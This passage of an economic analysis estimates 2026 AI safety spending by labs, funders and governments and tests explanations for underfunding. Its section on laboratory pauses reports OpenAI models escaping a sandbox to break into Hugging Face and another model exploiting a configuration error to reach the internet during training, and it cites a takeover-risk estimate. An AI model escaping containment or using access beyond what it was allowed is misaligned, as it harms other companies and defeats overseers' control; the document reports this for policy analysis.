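Money may be the wrong unit for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. Li Gan's model of a single laboratory, mentioned earlier, instead divides up computing power. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research, given a limit on how much service customers can lose.

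Taking chips from capability research slows progress, unlike taking them from customers. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. In the main example, a unit of computing power taken from research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But taking chips from research also delays the end of that research, when its chips would become available to customers.

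Which source is better to draw on therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can use afterward. If customers could use all of them, their share would rise to 95 percent, delay would sacrifice a lot of value, and safety should draw on customers' share. If they could use none, their share would stay at 45 percent, and safety should draw on capability research too. The two sources are equally good when customers' share would be 63.5 percent. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under the best rules Gan found, which can change the shares as AI advances.

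| Customer services given up during the takeoff period | Only customers pay | Research may also pay, customers can use all the freed chips | Research may also pay, customers can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

At the smallest sacrifice, it hardly matters whether the computing power for safety comes from customers or from slowing research, as long as most of the safety work comes early. The best rule starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research, when customers have less to lose because models are still weak and chips are fewer. At larger sacrifices, customers have so little computing power left that slowing research achieves the same safety with a smaller loss, even if customers could use every chip it frees.

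The answer can also change with the laboratory's starting point. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent of computing power, cutting it causes little delay and should be profitable however much computing power customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62 percent of its spending on computing power in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. Those figures include free users and internal use, so the research share may still be below the break-even point of about 64 percent.

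The probabilities of catastrophe in the table follow from Gan's assumptions. Besides the 75 percent, he takes from the AI Futures Project its judgment that a safety-case regime, in which developers must make the case that their systems are safe, would cut the probability to 40 percent. He himself chose to treat that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and he set the productivity of safety research to match. He also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top human experts, that a regulator can see and enforce how the laboratory uses its chips, and that safety research doesn't speed up capabilities. When he relaxes the last assumption, a fixed rule can leave the probability of catastrophe several percentage points higher than a rule chosen with full knowledge.

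The cheaper source stays the same when the starting risk is lower. Giving up 11.5 percent of services cuts a full-speed probability of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The services given up are less than 0.4 percent of what customers would otherwise receive over five years, which is small next to Jones's budgets.

Gan and Jones differ most on how much a given sacrifice reduces risk. In Gan's model, one laboratory can roughly halve a 5 percent risk by withholding about a ninth of its customer services for 18 months. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of the country's output reduces a 1 percent risk by only a quarter. Neither figure was measured. If safety research is nearly as productive as Gan assumes, even a small risk would justify much more of it. Jones's baseline, once the units match, supports no spending on a 1 percent risk.

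## What is spent on AI safety

Following Jones's advice to spend at least 1 percent of GDP on AI risk would cost the United States more than $310 billion a year. Worldwide, AI safety spending in 2026 is probably between $1.5 billion and $7 billion. The range is wide because AI companies publish little about their safety work and people disagree about what to count.

### What counts as safety work

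The narrowest definition of AI safety covers only research on preventing loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Most people would also include safeguards against misuse (such as filters that block requests for help with weapons), security against the theft of AI models, tests for dangerous abilities, and policy work.

Some definitions are much broader. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models, the effects of AI on young people, and defenses against biological threats and cyberattacks.

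Some work can also make a model both safer and easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions more reliably. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of computing power for research: 6 for work that is mainly about safety, 20 for work that helps safety and capability equally, and 74 for capability. Safety's share is 6 percent if none of the shared work counts as safety, 16 percent if half of it does, and 26 percent if all of it does.

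It is also unclear whether monitoring counts as AI safety spending. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The screening uses computing power and may prevent harm, but it isn't research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists monitoring separately from research in its sample log of a company's computing jobs.

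### Computing power at the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for the computing power it uses for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. The company says it included computing power because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

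About 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety between July 13 and 20, 2026, the dates given in the Israeli news report *אנתרופיק מציגה* (Globes). For research led by AI, the share was about 12 percent. The two figures can't be added because the 12 percent is a share of a smaller amount.

Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally, the strictest of the three rules in the example above. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. But the figures cover one week at one company, which sorted the work itself. Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power would be below 6 percent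 unless the rest, such as the power used to serve customers, also included a good deal of safety work.

Anthropic's draft prospectus for its planned stock market listing gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company told investors in the prospectus that the returns on safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

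Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Gan's figures suggest that most of this did not serve paying customers, but they do not show how much went to research. If research took between half and three-quarters of the total, 6 percent of the research spending would be $270 million to $400 million in six months, or roughly $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion a year. This rough estimate also assumes that the July week was typical.

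Outsiders cannot easily check figures like these. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job, including who ran it and on which chips, and then separate capability research from everything else. They warn that a simple version would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would be under strong pressure to game it. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all a company's computing power, the possible error is larger than the amount Anthropic reported for safety, which is 6 percent of its research computing alone.

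OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint republished, describes the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power. The company's announcement promised only 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of that original capacity every year while its total capacity doubled annually, the team would have received about 5 percent of the company's computing power over the four years.

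The team did not last that long. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved it, and Sutskever and Leike had left.

### Safety staff

Olson also asked the leading laboratories how many people they have working on safety. They declined to say, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. That was about 3 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

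The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws. It also counted staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But a web search misses people who don't describe their work online.

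OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none gave a better number. xAI did not respond. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so counting specialists "materially understates" the effort. The objection is reasonable. If all 11,000 employees spent one day a week on safety, they would do the work of 2,200 full-time people, but a count of full-time safety staff would include none of them. However, the companies know how their employees spend their time far better than Glass.ai does, and could settle the question by publishing that information.

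If each safety employee costs $1 million a year in pay and shares, which is an assumption, the 373 people cost about $0.4 billion a year. Three times as many people, about a tenth of the workforce, would cost about $1.1 billion.

### Grants from foundations and donors

Foundations and individual donors pay for much of the safety work done outside the AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders, what they gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Manifund, which raises money for individual projects, is one of the funders. Many of the figures are its best guesses from public information.

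| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Problem with the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate; no list of AI grants by November 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target from a page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes animal welfare and other causes |
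| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million | Money it plans to raise, not grants made |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Includes some work on other causes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | No results published by November 1 |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Some pass on other funders' money |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

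Field-wide totals depend heavily on the decisions of one couple, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from them and provided 72 percent of the 2025 total. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn is paying for the rest.

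The 2026 total is probably too high as a measure of grants for AI safety. Coefficient's public database lists $240.6 million of AI grants for the year so far. It omits at least three grants that Coefficient has announced: $160 million to an organization called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these to the database total, with half of the Redwood grant, gives about $450 million. If every other funder gave what it gave in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, the total for 2026 would be about $0.6 billion, roughly a third of the hopeful count.

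Funders also don't always give the money they announce. The Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found that this money seems not to have been given, and the figure is no longer on the foundation's website.

### Whether good projects go without money

These totals do not show whether another dollar would achieve anything, which is the marginal test. Results from small grant programs suggest that it would. In 2026, grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main round after planning for $14 million to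 $28 million.

Some of the rejected projects may have found funding elsewhere, and a reviewer's approval does not prove that a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Still, at this scale there seem to be more credible applicants than grants.

Large funders appear to have too few organizations to fund. In September 2026 Coefficient opened Project Tailwind, which invites people to found new AI safety organizations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient is probably recruiting founders because too few existing organizations could use such sums well. Grantmakers are also scarce. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, while the OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three staff for AI resilience and calls the team "still small." More money would help this part of the field slowly, because new organizations need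 time to hire and train people.

### Government money

Governments fund testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2023 the UK government gave £100 million to the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The EU's AI Office is harder to classify as safety spending because it helps enforce a law that covers much more than catastrophic risk.

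Governments also pay for outside research, often together with companies and charities. The UK institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that also appears in Manifund's list. Adding the whole fund to a total for government spending would count private money as public, and may count the same grant twice. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

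In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It valued the gift at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, but it was pricing its own product, and researchers cannot use computing power to hire people.

### A total for 2026

The table adds up the estimates for grants, staff and computing power. The low column includes nothing for safety computing at companies other than Anthropic, which is certainly too little. In the high column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are each assumed to spend as much on safety computing as the high estimate for Anthropic.

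| Spending in 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $0.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Safety computing at Anthropic | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Safety computing at four other developers | $0 | $3.2 billion |
| Safety staff at the companies Glass.ai studied | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total | $1.5 billion | $7.0 billion |

The totals leave out government budgets. If governments spent $500 million a year on AI safety, the low total would rise by a third and the high total by 7 percent. The totals also leave out any revenue companies lose when they pause training or delay a model for safety reasons.

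The largest unknown is what the companies spend. They account for between 60 and 73 percent of the total, depending on which column is right, yet only one row in the table starts from a share that a company measured itself. Better information about company spending could narrow the range by four billion dollars, while better information about grants would narrow it by about one billion.

Even worldwide AI safety spending equals only 0.005 to 0.02 percent of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion. Jones's minimum is 40 to 200 times as much. Shulman and Thornley propose up to $10 billion for AI safety over ten years, which is much closer to present spending. But theirs would be additional government money, which could go to projects that no company has a reason to fund.

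### Why comparisons with capital spending mislead

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since increased their planned spending. AI safety spending is between 0.2 and 1 percent of the $725 billion.

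That percentage is a poor comparison because most capital spending buys capacity to serve customers, and much of that capacity is never used to develop the most advanced models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve its own customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A data center that runs a bank's customer service software is counted in the $725 billion but adds little to the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system.

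The comparison also mixes a purchase with a running cost. A company records the whole cost of a chip as capital spending in the year it buys the chip, then uses it for several years. Researchers' salaries and grants usually pay for work done in the same year or soon after.

Spending on capability research is a better comparison. By Anthropic's count, about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety and 94 percent to everything else. In a hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen, capability research takes 66 percent of a company's whole computing budget in a race. If companies agree to slow down, it takes 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. The example shows how much a laboratory's research share could change without any change in its capital spending.

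Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories' share of the world's computing power to keep growing in 2026 and says it may become much larger within a few years. Capital spending would then be a better guide to capability research than it is now.

### How spending has changed

By Manifund's figures, grants for AI safety will more than triple between 2025 and 2026, from $566 million to $1.85 billion. Capital spending by the four technology companies was set to rise 77 percent over the same period. But the 2026 grant total is made up of hoped-for grants, while the 2025 total is mostly grants already made.

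Coefficient alone accounts for nearly half of the expected increase. It says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The AI grants identifiable for 2026 total $450 million, about a quarter more, with two months of the year left. The two sums may not cover exactly the same work.

Funders with longer records showed little sign of rapid growth before 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023. It had distributed most of the money by the end of 2025 and appears to be winding the fund down.

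A single week of data from Anthropic is not enough to show a similar trend for the laboratories. The company's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety's share stayed the same, Anthropic's spending on safety computing nearly quadrupled, faster than grants are expected to grow. It would have almost doubled even if the share had fallen by half. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would show whether safety is keeping up with the company's total computing.

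Much larger sums could come from the owners of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it planned to invest more than $1 billion over the next year. That figure covers several programs and counts agreements it has approved, not money it has paid out. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million for all causes. Anthropic may seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion when it lists its shares. If its founders and employees gave away shares worth 0.1 percent of that, they would be giving $2 billion, more than all the grants expected in 2026.

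Donors who hold such shares would have a financial interest in the companies whose risks their grants are meant to reduce. Some funders try to avoid this conflict. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it does not profit from companies its policy grants might affect.

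## Which economic reasons fit the AI spending pattern

Each proposed reason for underfunding implies something about who pays for AI safety, when they pay and what they buy. The events of 2026 allow a partial check. That year, a developer's AI systems broke into another company's computers, the developer slowed its own work, and American voters elected a new Congress. The check covers only one year in one country, and some of the reasons predict the same thing, so a reason can fit the record without being the cause.

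### What laboratories pay for themselves

If externalities explain the pattern, laboratories should fund safety work that protects their own business and leave research that benefits everyone to donors and governments. The spending figures roughly fit this prediction. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety in the week it reported, while foundations pay for much of the work outside the companies. Laboratories do contribute to shared research such as the UK's Alignment Project, but that fund is small.

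OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain. In July 2026 some of its models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated software environment for risky tests, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails because it expected the models to stay in the sandbox. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's unreleased Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk rules.

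In September, another model used a configuration error to reach the internet while still in training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on October 1. The company has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new requirements, including stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout training, slow its releases.

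Safety budgets leave out costs like these. OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power during the eleven days to have AI agents search its systems for weaknesses. Even if all its training chips had stood idle, it would have lost 3 percent of its yearly training capacity. Delaying a product may cost more. For example, if GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned an extra $200 million a month, a two-month delay would cost $400 million, as much as the low estimate for a year of safety staff at four laboratories. OpenAI has not published the real figure.

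A company that simply left safety to others would not have paused as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. But the pauses do not show that OpenAI was acting for the public, because a large part of the danger was to OpenAI itself. Models that break into other companies' systems expose their developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A firm in that position has its own reasons to spend on safety, but it will still spend less than society would want.

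The repairs also fit this middle position. OpenAI worked on containment after failures there had embarrassed it twice, and it now trains its most capable models without internet access. Outsiders benefited too, because the search found unknown flaws in open-source software, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers.

OpenAI also asks for shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind, as a company would if competition limited how careful it could be. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, so that others can follow its progress. If several laboratories did the same, they would come closer to the openness that makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's race model.

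### Whether action waited for harm

Some officials acted on AI before it had hurt anyone, although politicians with short horizons would be expected to do little until then. In June, a month before the break-in, the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model publicly yet, and the government approved access customer by customer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Fable, an Anthropic model, had already been blocked over the same worry about hacking. Also in June, members of Congress introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, and two House members were drafting a broader law.

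They introduced that law, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, the same week the break-in became public. It would let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, calling the break-in a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose." The incident helped her argument but did not prompt the bill.

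Most of the other federal measures came afterward. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety reviews (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work with 120 days to report (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), so its report should appear in February 2027. The task force also told laboratories to report incidents.

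By early December, the companies in the accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In Congress, members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of serious incidents.

The sequence resembles the aftermath of Three Mile Island more than that of a flood, because the government put new duties on an industry and the companies will pay for the auditors. The accord and the new task force are not research budgets, so a count of public money for AI safety would include little of the response. The head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, resigned in the week the break-in came to light, three months after taking the job.

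Officials may have acted early in June because the danger seemed close. A politician has little to gain from preventing a once-a-century tsunami, but hacking by AI models could embarrass a president within months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October that AI systems able to improve themselves without people were more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, which would be within the current president's term. Politicians' short horizons are a weaker excuse for neglecting a risk if it arrives that soon.

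Donors fit the prediction least well. Coefficient Giving and others were funding AI safety years before any AI system broke into anything, and none of them faces an election. OpenAI fits best, because it made its costliest changes after its models had escaped.

### What voters wanted

Many Americans pressed for limits on AI in 2026, which we would not expect if people respond weakly to the scale of a harm. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

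How much this appeared to matter to voters depends on what pollsters asked. In the same NBC poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 percent. Respondents in the same polling still placed AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The answers may differ because NBC asked about data centers alone, while Cygnal made people choose among several issues.

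Most opposition to data centers was also about concerns other than catastrophe. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65 percent opposed building data centers in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. A town that refuses a data center protects its water supply, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model.

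The simple prediction of weak demand therefore fails. A narrower version could still be right, in which people demand protection from visible local harms but give the largest possible harm no extra weight. Coleman and colleagues found something like this when Americans ranked extinction sixth among eight issues. The election results cannot confirm the narrower version, because no ballot measure was about paying for research on controlling AI.

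### Election money on both sides

Political donations are a different test, because the donors give up their own money. Public First, which supports stricter regulation and is backed by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on the midterms. That equals about a ninth of the AI safety grants Manifund counted for 2025. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million.

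Individual employees and investors gave as well. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and donors had spent $48 million on candidates by mid-October. One investor, Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi that he started giving after he saw how much Leading the Future was raising, because he feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence. These donors paid for a benefit that everyone would share, which complete free riders would not do.

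The two sides' records are hard to compare because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, against 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed. The groups opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent $15 million for Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

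The side that crypto and AI groups supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a winner by the morning after the election (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). This count combines two industries, and a strong Democratic year hurt the Republicans whom many of these donors preferred. It is better evidence that the money could not overcome voters' mood than that AI decided the races.

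### Insurance and the worst case

A lack of insurance should mean that no outsider charges laboratories for the danger they create, and the 2026 measures did not introduce such a charge. The accord relies on auditors, who report on a company's controls but collect no premium. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, so courts may make AI companies pay for some everyday harms. The business group Leadership Now Project has called for AI liability rules.

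No one charges laboratories for the risks they create, but it is unclear how much more they would spend on safety if someone did. Audits might eventually help insurers judge how careful a laboratory is.

Neglect of fat tails is a poor explanation for the AI spending pattern. Weitzman worried that analysts leave out the worst outcomes, but the main calculations for AI, by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley, deal with extinction or billions of deaths. The FRONTIER Act is explicitly about catastrophic risk. People who oppose more spending on AI safety usually dispute the probability of the worst case or what the money would achieve.

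### Disagreement about the odds

Low spending could reflect an honest belief that the danger is small. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI testing center, is near the opposite extreme. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover as high as 50 percent without significant additional precautions. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course a takeover attempt would, except that the models did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

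Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are much less sure. They accept that AI is automating more of AI research, but find it less clear how far this will speed up progress or create severe risks, and are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm. The best budget in Jones's model depends heavily on the probability of disaster, so people with such different beliefs would choose very different budgets even if no incentive distorted their choices.

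Disagreement about the risk explains governments' caution better than it explains the laboratories' spending. Amodei is worried enough to fund a campaign for regulation, yet safety gets only a small share of his company's research computing power. He could answer that a careful laboratory does more good at the frontier than behind it, but that argument depends on competition, which the race models already include.

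Some of the disagreement may come from secrecy. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information about automated research stays inside companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, and argued that anyone who believes this should publish the evidence. Such evidence would be a public good, because governments, insurers and rivals could all use it, but the company that released it would put itself at a disadvantage by helping its competitors. If companies withhold it for that reason, the externality is one cause of the disagreement.

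### Too few people and projects

Donors cannot usefully spend more if nobody is qualified to do the work. The earlier evidence of such a shortage was mixed. Small grant programs were rejecting credible applicants, while the largest funder was recruiting people to found new organizations.

Higher salaries at AI companies make the shortage worse outside them. American professors of philosophy, political science and economics typically earn between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that, according to Transformer. Several well-known academics, including Charles Jones, moved to the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind in 2026.

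These moves reduce the number of independent experts who can check what the laboratories claim, although they may not reduce the total amount of safety work, and people inside a laboratory can learn things that outsiders cannot. More grant money would help if it paid for competitive salaries, so part of the shortage is a result of low spending. The rest exists because it takes years to train a researcher.

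### Industry interests and the public

A few companies with billions of dollars at stake can organize more easily than millions of citizens who would each gain a little from safer AI. On this view, we should expect the industry to outspend its opponents and defeat rules that most people want. Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC, looked like a clear example when it began with $140 million in commitments.

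The group didn't keep that advantage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many employees objected, and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had helped fund the group, distanced himself from it. Anthropic supported the largest opposing group, so the industry was also divided. The fight was therefore partly among AI companies and their employees, rather than between the industry and an unorganized public.

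Companies do have an advantage in blocking laws. A federal bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can still veto it. Democrats won 56 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republicans to reach 60. State legislatures have also backed down. A Utah bill that required large AI developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote. Colorado replaced its AI law with a lighter one after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued.

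The industry has also lost some of these fights. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto. Industry influence can more easily explain weak or late rules than low government spending on safety research, which companies have less reason to oppose.

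### Rivalry with China

Some policymakers fear that if American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. The argument has some force, because Chinese companies have much weaker safety practices, according to Transformer, and they tend to release their models for anyone to download. A safety measure that caused the United States to lose its lead could therefore make the world less safe. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July, officials debated sanctions against companies that copy American systems.

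Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If he is right, an 11-day pause would shrink the United States' lead over China only a little, although one American laboratory might lose more ground to another.

American policy has also been too inconsistent for rivalry with China to be its main guide. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers. That is more than Huawei expected to make for all Chinese companies that year, though the chips are of different kinds and none of the American ones had shipped by May. A government intent on staying ahead would hardly have approved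 those sales, or held back two of its own companies' models in June.

### Safety work that improves the product

Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, so budgeting it as product development understates the safety effort. This overlap fits the prediction about externalities, since a self-interested company would fund the safety work that helps sales.

However, the overlap between better safety and better products is incomplete. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards, so a model can be good enough to sell before it is safe enough to release.

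### The case that AI has too many safeguards

Critics of regulation argue that AI is already too restricted. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, says that some state online safety laws conflict, for example by requiring websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may keep. He argues that the burden falls hardest on small companies, which may leave states where complying is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

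CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in added tax revenue from faster use of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if it is right, the marginal test can still favor regulation. If a fifth of extra income becomes federal tax, the added revenue implies that state laws would reduce income by about $2.8 trillion. At $10 million per life for 340 million Americans, the laws would be worth that cost if they lowered the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points. Many state laws instead address problems such as deepfakes and fraud, so other benefits would have to justify their cost.

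Legion, a start-up that makes legal software, sued over the federal government's restrictions on Anthropic's models and called the harm to its business "existential." National Security Agency analysts who had been testing Mythos, another Anthropic model, reportedly lost access to it during the dispute, so a safeguard against hacking may have weakened the country's defenses. Transformer, which welcomed the government's intervention, conceded that officials had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release.

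Safeguards can also protect leading companies from competition. David Sacks, a critic of the leading laboratories, accused them in July of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Fist and colleagues share some of this concern and warn that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centers. They therefore recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risks prove small, such as requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research.

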